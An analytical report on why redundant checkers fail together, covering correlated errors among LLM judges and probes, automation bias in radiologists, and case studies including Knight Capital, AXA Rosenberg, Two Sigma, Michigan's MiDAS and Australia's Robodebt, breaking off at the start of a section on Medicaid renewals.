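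Three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were far more accurate on a subset of the same data, at about 92%. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their three votes were equivalent to only 1.4 independent votes. Errors by leading models can therefore be less independent than errors by much weaker models, even when the leading models come from different companies. This fits the earlier finding that capable models make similar mistakes.

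*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, and the best single model was right on 90.5%, but for 98.4% of the questions at least one model chose the right answer. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option.

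Manrique and colleagues attribute the poor result of the vote to correlated errors. The weak models must have contributed, since the worst was right only 58% of the time, but weakness alone cannot explain the result. The 15 models averaged about 75% accuracy, and a majority vote of 15 independent models at that level would be right about 98% of the time.

### Accuracy and independence

These findings suggest choosing a checker from a different company or model family, so that its errors differ as much as possible. Gorbett and colleagues tested this advice with 15 open-weight models from five families and five sets of true and false statements, giving 498 combinations of a model pair and a dataset. They measured false agreement as the share of false statements that both models accepted. For most comparisons they used linear probes rather than the models' written answers. These probes are simple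 classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity whether it represents a statement as true.

Pairing models from different families reduced the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one type of probe, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The formula shows why the gain was so small. If two checkers each accept 20% of false statements, both will accept the same false statement 4% of the time by chance alone. A correlation of 0.36 adds 5.8 percentage points, for a total of 9.8%, while a correlation of 0.26 adds 4.2 points, for a total of 8.2%. Lowering the correlation does not change the 4%. Halving both error rates to 10% while keeping the correlation at 0.36 would reduce the total to 4.2%, because both the chance term and the correlation term shrink.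 The gain in the experiment was even smaller, partly because two of the five families contained only one model each. These two models were less accurate than average and appeared only in cross-family pairs, which made those pairs look worse. When the researchers excluded them, using different families improved results by about one percentage point with one type of probe and not at all with the other.

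False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs of models, so choosing a checker by family alone could easily lead to a worse one. Reading the models' internal activity instead of their written answers reduced false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1%. This change mainly improved accuracy, and the errors remained at least as correlated as before.

In the ten-judge study, the leading models' errors are much more correlated than those of the weaker open-weight models, but a pair of leading models still misses far fewer errors because each one is wrong less often. By the same arithmetic, two leading models with an error rate of 8% and a correlation of 0.56 are both wrong about 4.8% of the time. Two of the weaker models, with an error rate of about 34% and a correlation of 0.20, are both wrong about 16% of the time.

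But accuracy can't always be improved, and replacing a supplier may be much easier than halving an error rate. An average can also hide a new fault. The agency's second program might be right on 99.9% of past cases and still repeat every error that the new payroll export causes, because it reads the same field. The formula still holds for those 14,000 claimants, but both programs have an error rate of 100% on their cases.

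### What a consistency check can certify

All of these studies needed correct answers to count shared errors, but a pipeline in operation usually has none. Gorbett and colleagues propose a partial solution. They give both checkers two statements of which exactly one must be true, for example that 61 is below 72 and that it is above 72. A checker that accepts both has made an error, which can be detected without knowing which statement is true. If both checkers accept both statements, they must share an error. The rate at which this happens, called the consistency floor, is the minimum possible rate of false agreement.

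Suppose two checkers judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false statement in ten. In six of those ten, both also accept the true statement. False agreement is then 10% and the floor is 6%. In the other four, at least one checker accepts the false statement and rejects the true one, which Gorbett and colleagues call a flip. A checker that flips is consistent, so nothing distinguishes its answers from correct ones.

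In the experiments, the floor was between 30% and 78% of the actual false agreement in written answers, depending on the dataset, after the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes. For probes, the range was 5% to 77%. On one dataset, 37% of what two models both accepted in their written answers was false, and the check could certify that at least 11% was false without access to the correct answers.

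The floor is only a minimum, and Gorbett and colleagues prove that unlabelled answers cannot establish a higher one without further assumptions about which statements are true. A floor of zero is therefore no evidence that two checkers are reliable. Consistent checkers, which an organisation would normally prefer, tend to have the lowest floors. The check also fails if someone writes a pair badly and both statements are true.

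In the invented agency, a consistency check would find nothing. If staff asked both programs whether the shop assistant earned more than $500 a fortnight, and then whether she earned $500 or less, both would answer yes and then no, which is consistent but wrong.

Staff who know that some shared errors exist still don't know which cases to examine. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector on examples of false agreement to rank the statements that both models had accepted. On one dataset, the top 10% of the ranking contained 78% of the false agreements. The detector was much less accurate on datasets it had not seen in training, so an organisation could not count on it to catch new kinds of error.

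### What a different checker still adds

A second checker with correlated errors can still be worth having. In the experiment with coding agents, Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three from the 48 programs and let each group vote. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group.

Voting reduced failures almost entirely by overruling the worst programs. One program failed on 10,469 inputs, but no group failed on more than 419, because two sound programs could outvote a bad one. At the 95th percentile, where most failures came from mistakes that many programs shared, voting cut the number of failures only from 429 to 419. Voting protects an organisation that has unknowingly chosen an unusually bad program, but it does little against an error that most of the programs make.

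This also helps to reconcile the studies of panels. In the Colombian test, the majority vote scored 84%, which was worse than the best model but much better than the average model's 75%. An organisation that knows which model is best should use that one, but an organisation facing a new type of case often doesn't know and may be better off with the vote.

Mixing strong and weak models can also add independent information. When Hossain and colleagues added five open-weight judges to six leading ones, the effective number of votes rose from 1.9 to 3.8 and the majority's accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%, but the three most accurate judges did better on their own, at 93.3%. The additional votes may therefore be more useful for flagging doubtful cases than for deciding them.

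In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) reviewed industrial use of N-version programming and found clear evidence that it improved reliability, but no agreement on how much. Airbus used different software versions in the A320 and several later aircraft. Boeing decided against this for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted communication between its software and system engineers, which the company relied on to find mistakes in the requirements. Those mistakes matter because a second team working from the same wrong specification will implement the same wrong rule.

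The review also describes functional diversity, in which two systems measure the same thing in different ways. An aircraft can estimate its speed with instruments that work on different physical principles, so a fault that affects one need not affect the other. A benefit agency could similarly compare the employer's pay figure with a payslip or with deposits in the claimant's bank account. When the most likely faults are in the data, using a different source of evidence helps more than using a different model. A simple program that compared $650 with a $300 deposit would have exposed the payroll error on the first day, while an excellent second model that read the same field would have missed it.

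### A human who sees the machine's answer first

Many organisations use a person, such as an official, a doctor or a moderator, as the second checker. People make different mistakes from software, so their errors should be fairly independent of the software's if they judge the case themselves. But the reviewer usually sees the software's answer first and then decides whether to change it.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough scrutiny, even when other evidence contradicts it. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, measured it in 27 radiologists, who rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspected breast cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the other 40 were deliberately wrong.

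Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%. The experiment doesn't measure how often reviewers go along with errors in routine work, where wrong suggestions are usually much rarer than the 12 in 40 used here. Reviewers might be less watchful when errors are rarer, because they have little reason to look closely at the output of a machine that is nearly always right.

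The false-agreement formula also applies when a reviewer sees the model's answer. Suppose a model is wrong on 5% of cases and a reviewer would be wrong on 10% without seeing the model's answer. If their errors were independent, 0.5% of cases would pass with an error. If the reviewer accepts half of the model's wrong answers, 2.5% of cases pass with an error, about as many as with two programs that have these same error rates and an error correlation of 0.3. Seeing the model's answer creates this correlation, even though the reviewer's weaknesses might be very different from the model's. In Michigan, many automated fraud findings turned out to be wrong even though staff had reviewed them.

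Reviewers can avoid being influenced by the machine's judgement if they record their own before they see it. This takes longer because they must work through each case from the beginning, and they will usually reach the same answer as the machine, so most organisations could do it only for a sample of cases.

Independent judgement also requires independent information. An official with no automation bias who calculates the shop assistant's payment by hand will still arrive at $125 if the screen gives her pay as $650.

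### The same model in many organisations

If one organisation wrongly rejects a person, they can normally try another, which acts as a kind of second checker. This protection weakens if the organisations use the same model. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which every firm had the same job description and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If all the firms ranked applicants with one model, they would interview the same quarter, and the rest would get no interviews.

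When each of 20 firms picked a model at random, about 20% of applicants still received no interview. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. Some of the applicants whom every firm rejected were probably poor matches, so the 20% is not an error rate. But the rejected group would include any applicant whom the models misjudge for a shared reason, and none of the 20 firms would see a disagreement that might reveal the mistake.

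## Trading systems: errors stopped in minutes and errors hidden for years

Trading firms have a strong reason to notice mistakes quickly, because wrong trades cost money, and their software tracks that money all day. At the broker Knight Capital, senior staff saw trouble as soon as the market opened on 1 August 2012, but the firm took 45 minutes to stop it. At the investment manager AXA Rosenberg, a coding error distorted clients' portfolios for more than two years before an employee found it.

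### Knight Capital's eighth server

Knight, a broker in Jersey City, accounted for about a tenth of trading in shares listed in the United States. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructs the incident. Knight consented to the order without admitting the findings.

Knight used an order router called SMARS, which split customers' orders, called parent orders, into smaller child orders and sent them to exchanges and other trading venues. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares, SMARS might send ten child orders for 100 shares each. It needed a running count of the shares it had bought so that it would stop at 1,000.

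Power Peg, an old function in SMARS, had such a counter. Knight stopped using the function in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 its programmers moved the counter earlier in the SMARS code to use it in another application, and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, any order that reached Power Peg would have set off child orders without end, but no order reached it for seven years.

In 2012 the New York Stock Exchange was about to start its Retail Liquidity Program, a new scheme for small investors' orders. Knight's programmers wrote code for the scheme to replace the Power Peg code, and reused a yes-or-no flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A "yes" sent the order to the new scheme on servers with the new code, but still started Power Peg on servers with the old code.

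Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time, and a technician missed one of the eight. Nobody noticed the mistake, and Knight had no written procedure that required a second technician to check the work.

Companies release software in stages so that a fault appears on a few servers before it reaches the rest. This works only if the new code handles live cases during the trial. The exchange's scheme did not start until 1 August, so presumably no customer order carried the flag before then. Three days of ordinary trading at Knight therefore tested neither the new code on seven servers nor the old code on the eighth. Sending a test order with the flag to each server would probably have exposed the difference.

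When the market opened at 9:30 on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg and sent child orders continuously, however many shares Knight had already bought or sold. Over 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 19,000 trades per order. (The SEC (2013) wrote in its press release that the router sent more than 4 million orders. The settlement itself refers to millions of orders and 4 million completed trades.)

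Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and had sold short about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10%, so some other investors got worse prices than they would otherwise have had, and some got better ones.

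### The signals at Knight

Knight had several signals of the error, one of them before the first wrong trade.

| Signal | When it was available | Why it did not stop the orders |
|---|---|---|
| 97 automatic e-mails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled" | From about 8:01, an hour and a half before the market opened | Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them |
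| A record that the customers' orders were already complete | As soon as each order was complete | Another part of the order system had the record, but SMARS did not receive it |
| The "33 Account", a holding account with a $2 million limit | From the opening | Knight had not linked the limit to any automatic stop |
| PMON, the program that staff used to watch positions | From the opening | It sent no alerts, did not display the limits and fell behind when volume was high |

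The e-mails came from a separate set of orders, which customers had marked for trading before the market opened. The same missed server caused them. They named a function that Knight had retired nine years earlier, which would have given an engineer a good clue to the cause, but nobody acted on them before the opening or used them afterwards to diagnose the problem.

The 33 Account was harder to interpret because it temporarily held several kinds of position, including trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. Senior staff saw a large balance building up in it when the market opened but could not quickly tell where it came from. Anyone watching PMON also had to remember the $2 million limit to realise that the account had exceeded it.

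Most of Knight's other controls checked orders before they reached SMARS, so they could not catch the error, because the 212 customer orders were themselves normal. A cap on order prices did not apply to these orders because customers had sent them before the opening, and it could not have detected duplicate child orders anyway. Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. Such a reconciliation check would have found the mismatch without anyone needing to know about Power Peg.

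An automatic stop on the 33 Account could have acted within seconds. Knight built up $6.65 billion in unwanted positions ($3.5 billion + $3.15 billion) in 45 minutes, an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, the account would have passed its $2 million limit in less than a second. The pace was almost certainly uneven, but even at a tenth of the average, the account would have reached the limit in about eight seconds.

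A $2 million limit might have been too tight for an automatic stop, since the account also held positions from ordinary business and false alarms would have interrupted trading. But a $100 million limit would still have halted the router after about 40 seconds at its average pace. Knight lost about 7% of the value of its final positions, which on $100 million would be about $7 million.

### Why removing the new code made matters worse

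The SEC does not say when anyone at Knight accepted that the router was at fault. Senior staff saw the positions at the opening, so Knight probably recognized the fault within minutes, and much of the exposure came afterwards, as seems to have happened at Equifax.

Knight had no procedure for such an incident, and its staff had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. The technology team looked for the cause while SMARS was still sending orders. At one point, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly.

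Going back to the previous version made Knight's problem worse. That version contained Power Peg, and new orders were still arriving with the flag that started it, so the seven good servers began to behave like the eighth. If Knight spread the flagged orders evenly, the share that went wrong rose from one in eight to all of them. The decision was understandable, because the trouble began on the first day the new code was in use and going back is a common remedy for a bad release. At Equifax it would have prevented most of the wrong scores.

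Reverting to the old code would have been safe only if Knight had also stopped setting the flag. Disconnecting SMARS would have stopped the errors whatever their cause, but it would also have delayed genuine orders while engineers looked for the fault.

Knight had a smaller warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly kept using data from a weekend disaster recovery test after the market opened on Monday. The firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight limited that system's hours, made it stop after its first trade and added an item to a checklist, but did not check whether other systems could also send wrong orders. Its compliance reviews also did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. They mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked.

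Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under a rule that requires brokers to have controls on the orders they send to the market.

### AXA Rosenberg's missing conversion

AXA Rosenberg managed shares for pension funds and other large investors, using software that chose them largely without human involvement. The SEC described the firm's error in *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011), which the firm settled without admitting or denying the findings.

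The software had three parts. The first estimated which companies were good value. The second, the Risk Model, estimated how risky each holding was. The third, the Optimizer, weighed value against risk and recommended a portfolio. Some risks were specific to one company. Others were common-factor risks, which companies in the same industry or country share. A portfolio full of oil companies has a high common-factor risk because a fall in the oil price may hurt all of them at once.

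In April 2007 the firm began to use a new Risk Model. Some parts of the model sent figures to the Optimizer as percentages and others as decimals, but the Optimizer needed them all as percentages. The two programmers who wrote the code linking the two systems left out the conversion. Suppose a company's own risk and its industry risk were both 5%, but the Risk Model sent the first as "5" and the second as "0.05". The Optimizer would treat the industry risk as a hundredth of its true size and count almost no added risk from buying more shares in the same industry. The SEC found that the error effectively eliminated the control on common-factor risks.

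This is the same type of fault as the monthly pay figure in the invented benefit agency. The firm's pre-release simulations missed the error, and nobody independently checked the two programmers' work.

### Why the returns did not reveal it

Holding too many shares from one industry can make or lose money. Suppose the error gave a $100 million portfolio an extra four percentage points of bank shares. In a month when banks did 5% worse than the rest of the portfolio, this would cost 0.04 × 0.05 × $100 million = $200,000. In a month when banks did 5% better, the portfolio would gain the same amount. The error therefore mostly made returns more volatile, and its net cost depended on which industries did badly.

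Cornerstone Research, a consultancy, later used a similar calculation to measure the harm. It estimated each client account's extra exposure to common factors each month and the resulting gain or loss, then carried that result forward. It put the total loss at about $217 million across 608 of the firm's 1,421 portfolios.

That loss was small compared with the normal swings in the portfolios' value. AXA Rosenberg managed about $70 billion at the end of 2009, according to Insurance Journal (2011). If the 608 portfolios were of average size, they held about $30 billion, and the loss came to about 0.3% of that a year.

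Suppose a portfolio's yearly return typically differs from its benchmark by about 3 percentage points in either direction (the standard deviation). A client would then need (2 × 3 / 0.3)² = 400 years of returns for an average shortfall of 0.3 points to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for statistical evidence. Pooling the 608 portfolios helps much less than their number suggests, because the same software chose them all. If their deviations had a correlation of 0.3, they would provide about as much evidence as 608 / (1 + 607 × 0.3) ≈ 3 independent portfolios, and reaching the threshold would still take more than a century. These figures are rough, and some clients must have lost far more than the average, but the calculation shows why returns alone were a poor signal.

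When Axa Rosenberg finally wrote to its clients, it said it was extremely difficult to determine whether the coding error had significantly affected performance, according to Finextra's *Axa Rosenberg discovers coding error in risk program*.

The holdings were more informative because they showed how much of a portfolio was in each industry on any day. Clients complained that their portfolios had too much in some industries, and by early 2009 these complaints had led a team in London to start testing the model. But the firm did not share its algorithms with clients, according to an investors' complaint quoted by Courthouse News. Even inside the firm, only a small group had full access to the code.

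In June 2009 an employee preparing the next version of the Risk Model compared it with the existing one, noticed unexpected results, and traced them to the missing conversion. The simulations in 2007 had not revealed the error, but this comparison did because the new version did not repeat it.

### From recognition to disclosure

Late that month, the employee reported the error at a meeting and argued for fixing it immediately. The SEC found (*In the Matter of Barr M. Rosenberg*, 2011) that Barr Rosenberg, the firm's co-founder and chairman, told the staff to keep quiet and leave the error in place until the new Risk Model was ready. When the employee asked whether to tell the global chief investment officer, Rosenberg said no. Rosenberg also settled without admitting or denying the findings.

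Rosenberg accepted that there was an error, so this counts as recognition, which came about 26 months after onset. The officials who delayed the correction in the invented agency believed the rule was working, but here the most senior person involved knew the model was wrong and kept it running.

Staff did not report the breakdown, although the firm's written policy required them to tell the chief executive, the chief investment officer or the general counsel about any breakdown in risk controls that had cost $25,000 or could cost $100,000. In July, the firm told a client that market volatility explained its poor results. In August, it told a fund client that the control on common-factor risks was working.

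By then the London team was getting close to the cause, and in early September employees who knew about the error admitted it to the team. On 24 September the firm's investment committee approved a correction, though some members did not know it was correcting an error. The fix reached US portfolios that month and the others in late October and early November. In early October, when a director asked the board about the model's poor results, Rosenberg answered that he was "not aware of significant" mistakes.

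The chief executive learned of the error in late November 2009, when an employee felt obliged to tell him. An internal investigation lasted until mid-March 2010. AXA Rosenberg told the SEC on 31 March, at the end of the first day of an inspection at its offices, and told its clients on 15 April, more than nine months after the error was recognised and about five months after the last portfolios were corrected.

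The three to four months between recognizing the error and correcting it cost clients roughly $20 million to $30 million, assuming the $217 million built up evenly from April 2007 to the autumn of 2009, at about $7 million a month. This is an approximation, because the true cost varied with the markets.

Under the February 2011 settlement, the firm agreed to pay clients the full $217 million, plus a $25 million penalty. Rosenberg paid $2.5 million and accepted a ban from the industry. Insurance Journal reported a $65 million settlement with investors who had sued. The firm's assets fell from about $70 billion to $29 billion by June 2011, partly because clients left over the error.

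### Two Sigma's copied forecasts

In the third case, the SEC alleges that Jian Wu, a modeller at the investment firm Two Sigma, deliberately and secretly altered at least 14 models between November 2021 and August 2023 (*Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers*, 2025). Two Sigma used the models to predict how securities would perform and to decide what to buy and sell for clients. Wu had told the firm that the models produced unique forecasts, but his changes allegedly made them nearly copy the forecasts of other Two Sigma models and earned him millions of dollars in performance pay.

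Copied forecasts matter because investors usually trust several models more than a single model. Suppose a firm puts $20 million behind each of five models because it believes their forecasts are independent. If four of them copy the fifth, the firm has put $100 million behind a single forecast. The effective number of models, in the sense used for decisions and checkers, is one. The SEC alleges that Two Sigma traded in different amounts, concentrations and frequencies than it had intended, and that certain clients lost at least $165 million, which the firm repaid.

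A check on each model's accuracy might not have revealed the changes, because a copy of a good forecast is as accurate as the original. Comparing the models' forecasts with one another, or each live model with the last version the firm had approved, would make the changes easier to see.

The alleged changes lasted about 21 months. The SEC's announcement does not explain how Two Sigma discovered them, so it is unclear whether they ended because someone noticed. The SEC had already issued an order against the firm itself in January 2025. Prosecutors criminally charged Jian Wu in September 2025, but Foley & Lardner's *Parallel SEC-Criminal Actions Have Not Gone Away* (2025) reported that they considered him a fugitive, so the allegations had not yet gone to trial.

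### Losses that stand out and losses that do not

Knight's error was conspicuous because it cost about $10 million a minute. AXA Rosenberg's cost about $7 million a month, spread over hundreds of portfolios whose value moved by much more than that every day.

Knight also knew roughly how large its 33 Account should be. The balance was supposed to stay below $2 million, so a balance in the billions was wrong whatever the market did, and people could see this without knowing which trades were right. AXA Rosenberg had no such benchmark for its returns, because nobody knew what a correct portfolio would have earned. Even after the firm knew about the error, measuring its effect required a month-by-month reconstruction.

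Concealment also lengthened the two slow cases. At AXA Rosenberg it began only after an employee had found the error, so it does not explain the first 26 months. At Two Sigma, if the allegations are true, the changes were hidden from the start. The 21 months are then an example of how long a firm can overlook changes that someone is trying to hide, and it might notice an accidental error sooner.

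Three cases cannot show how long model errors usually last in the industry. The SEC publishes orders mainly about failures that did serious harm or broke its rules, so a firm that found a scaling mistake in a week and corrected it would probably not appear in them. Knight's controls were also not good at finding defects in general. The broken counter had been on its servers since 2005, and the firm learned about it only when the losses began.

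## Benefit systems: wrong decisions that continued for years

A benefit agency gains money when its software wrongly records claimants as being in debt, so the error does not show up as a loss in its accounts the way Knight Capital's did. Michigan's unemployment agency made such errors for 22 months, and Australia's welfare department made them for more than four years. Both used a shortcut called income averaging.

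### Income averaging

Benefit rules usually depend on what a claimant earned in a particular week or fortnight, but tax offices and employers often report pay for a whole year or quarter. Income averaging estimates the shorter-term earnings by dividing the total evenly over the period.

Suppose a man earns $12,000 between January and March, loses his job, and claims income support for the other nine months. Every fortnight he truthfully reports that he earned nothing. If the agency divides the $12,000 on his annual tax record by 26, he appears to have hidden $462 of income in every fortnight of his claim. Under the invented benefit agency's payment rule, that income would have entitled him to only 400 − 0.5 × (462 − 100) = $219 a fortnight, $181 less than he received. Over nine months, the difference adds up to a false debt of about $3,500.

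Another man might have actually earned $462 every fortnight, claimed for the same nine months and reported no income. His tax record and calculated debt would be the same, but he would really owe the money. Telling the two men apart would take a payslip or bank statement, because their annual figures are identical.

Averaging therefore works for people with steady earnings but fails for people whose work starts, stops or varies. Many claimants are in the second group, because losing work is a common reason to claim.

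### Michigan's MiDAS

In October 2013 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, to process claims and detect fraud. The agency spread wages evenly over each quarter. If a woman earned $5,200 in the first four weeks of a quarter and claimed benefits for the other nine, her wages averaged $400 a week over all 13 weeks, so she seemed to have worked while claiming.

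A mismatch like this could at most suggest an overpayment. Fraud also requires intent, and an average contains no evidence of intent. But until August 2015, MiDAS could issue a fraud finding against a claimant and add a penalty without any staff member looking at the case.

The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) describes two claimants' cases. Grant Bauserman drew benefits from September 2013 to March 2014. In December 2014 the agency accused him of intentionally misleading it and demanded $19,910, including penalties and interest. He protested on time through the agency's website, but the agency still took his tax refund in June 2015. That September it reviewed what he had sent, declared its own findings "null and void" and later returned the money. Teddy Broe missed the first messages about his case because the agency sent them to an online account he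 had stopped using when his benefits ended. He learned of the case after the deadline to protest had passed, and the agency also took his tax refunds before it reversed its decision.

The fund that holds penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million by late 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review*. It had already passed $69 million about a year after MiDAS started. The agency's managers could have read this growth as a warning, but better fraud detection would also have made the fund grow, so they could not tell from the balance alone whether MiDAS was catching more fraud or making wrong decisions.

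Appeals were a better signal, though an imperfect one. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reported that the backlog of cases waiting for a judge peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015. It had begun to rise in June 2013, before MiDAS started, so MiDAS cannot explain all of it. The outcomes of appeals were a clearer signal. In February 2016 the state auditor found that judges had upheld the accusation in only 8% of fraud appeals, according to OPEN MINDS's *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). In other appeals, they sided with the agency only 21% of the time.

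The same system also weakened this signal, because people who never hear of an accusation, or do not understand it, add nothing to the count of appeals. The auditor found in April 2016 that in 2014 the agency had not given accused people adequate notice, so they could not appeal in time. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reported that the agency also needed to explain better why it was accusing them.

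### Four error rates for one system

Published error rates for MiDAS range from 47.5% to 93%, mainly because they cover different cases.

| Share reversed | Cases covered | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | Fraud findings that claimants appealed | State auditor, February 2016 |
| 93% | 22,427 findings that the computer made alone | Agency review, 2016 |
| 47.5% | 14,454 of about 28,000 findings in which staff had some part | Agency review, up to May 2017 |
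| 85% | Probably the findings that the computer made alone, out of 62,784 in all | Agency's final review, August 2017 |

The Associated Press (2017) specified that the 93% figure applied to cases the computer had decided. The 47.5% figure comes from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), which gives 6,872 reversals.

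The 85% reversal rate is much more likely to cover only the computer's own findings than all 62,784 accusations, which involved 49,910 people. Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017) reported it as the share of all accusations, which would mean about 53,400 reversals. The two earlier reviews had covered 36,881 cases and reversed about 27,700, so the agency would have had to reverse 99% of the remaining 25,900. But staff had taken part in about half of the remaining cases, and the agency had been upholding more than half of such cases. If the agency kept reversing 47.5% of the staff cases, the overall share would be nearer 70%, or more than 40,000 accusations.

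The agency reversed some findings without establishing that the claimant was innocent. In 72% of the reversals among the staff cases, the original finding relied on averaging wages, a practice the US Department of Labor later disallowed. The agency reversed these cases unless the employer supplied weekly wages, which employers often didn't do. Some of these claimants may have worked while claiming benefits, but the agency had no evidence of it. Other reversals exposed clearer failures. In 15% of reversals the agency got new information by contacting the claimant, and in 5% there had been no overpayment.

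Staff did not receive a random sample of cases, and the ones they handled may have been stronger from the start, so the gap between 93% and 47.5% also does not measure how many errors they caught. Staff were still wrong about half the time. Automation bias may have contributed, but the averaged wages would have misled a careful reviewer too.

### The agency's defence

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped automatic fraud findings in August 2015, so it had accepted by then that something was wrong. When the auditor reported six months later, the agency said it generally agreed with the findings and had begun to act on them. Its spokesman said in late 2016 that trained staff now decided every fraud case and contacted the claimant or employer where necessary. The agency also agreed not to collect money while an appeal was pending, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency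 reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). That rule would have prevented it from taking Bauserman's tax refund.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency announced refunds of $20.8 million in August 2017 but did not accept that it owed damages. In a brief to the state's highest court, the agency argued that no policy had required the alleged violations, that claimants had other remedies, and that only the legislature could create a right to compensation (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2021). The court rejected these arguments in 2022 and allowed the claimants to sue for damages. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, reported that a court approved a further $20 million for about 3,000 claimants in January 2024, more than eight years after the automated decisions stopped.

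### Australia's Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name of a scheme that the Australian Department of Human Services ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the method. The department took a person's annual pay from the tax office, divided it over the fortnights of the year, and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, it asked the person to prove that the report had been right, and demanded repayment from anyone who did not. The department went back as far as the 2010–11 tax year, so some people had to find evidence of pay from five or more years earlier.

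According to the law blog barnoldlaw (2023), the department deducted money from people who were still on benefits, asked others to agree to repay, and sent debt collectors to those who did not respond. It could also take their tax refunds. Pilots began in 2015 and the online platform started in September 2016.

Australia's Robodebt scheme wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, or about $2,000 each (The New Daily, 2023). The responsible minister spoke of 433,000 victims, and the *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives more than 500,000. The larger counts probably include people who received a demand but never paid, or who went through the process and ended up owing nothing.

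The first available signal came in 2014, before the scheme raised any debts. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefit policy, received legal advice that averaging might not be consistent with social security law. The Royal Commission into the scheme found that the March 2015 submission to cabinet mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled officials at Social Services while they were preparing the submission.

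By the end of 2016, the press was reporting wrong debts and asking whether the scheme was lawful. The department paused it in January 2017, then resumed it and ran it until late 2019. If the pause ended when the Ombudsman reported in April 2017, roughly nine-tenths of the online platform's operating time came after this criticism was public.

### Why Robodebt outlasted its critics

The scheme continued partly because it passed an outside check. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in early 2017 and concluded in April that the scheme complied with the law. The Ombudsman had received both the 2014 advice and newer advice that supported the scheme. But the Royal Commission found that the newer advice was wrong and that the lawyer who gave it had been under pressure. It also found that officials had falsely told the Ombudsman that the department changed the scheme after 2014 to meet the legal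 objection. The National Anti-Corruption Commission agreed that one of those officials, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It judged the admissible evidence too weak to prosecute her or Withnell, and cleared four others, including Scott Morrison, the minister responsible when cabinet approved the scheme.

Tribunals were a second source of warnings. Claimants could challenge a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* refers to numerous first-tier decisions against averaging. Each decision settled only one person's debt, and the department kept averaging for everyone else. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended creating a system to bring significant tribunal decisions to senior officials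 and publishing first-tier decisions with policy implications. It also recommended that departments finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why not, and that managers respond to feedback from frontline staff.

The Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra* contains two Royal Commission findings on how the government answered critics in public. In 2017 the government used the media for a counter-attack that singled out recipients who had complained. It also repeatedly claimed that the scheme had not changed how the department assessed income or calculated debts. The claim had some basis, since the department had matched its data with other records for years before 2015, but the Royal Commission rejected it.

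Commissioner Catherine Holmes wrote that public servants went to great lengths to oblige ministers who wanted savings. She named the Ombudsman and the tribunal among four checks that had not hindered the scheme. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* reproduces her remarks.

The problem was recognised in September 2019, when the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, advised that aspects of averaging broke the law. In November the government said it would no longer raise debts solely from averaged income, and in 2020 it cancelled the debts and promised repayment. Stuart Robert, the minister when the scheme ended, has said he worked hard to get the legal advice and close the scheme. The Goulburn Post also reported that Renee Leon, the head of Human Services, gave evidence that he had at first dismissed her calls to end it.

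### Medicaid renewals by household

Medicaid is public health insurance for people in the United States with low incomes or disabilities, run jointly by the federal government and the states. During the pandemic, states generally could not remove people from it. In spring 2023 they began checking everyone's eligibility again, in many cases for the first time in years.

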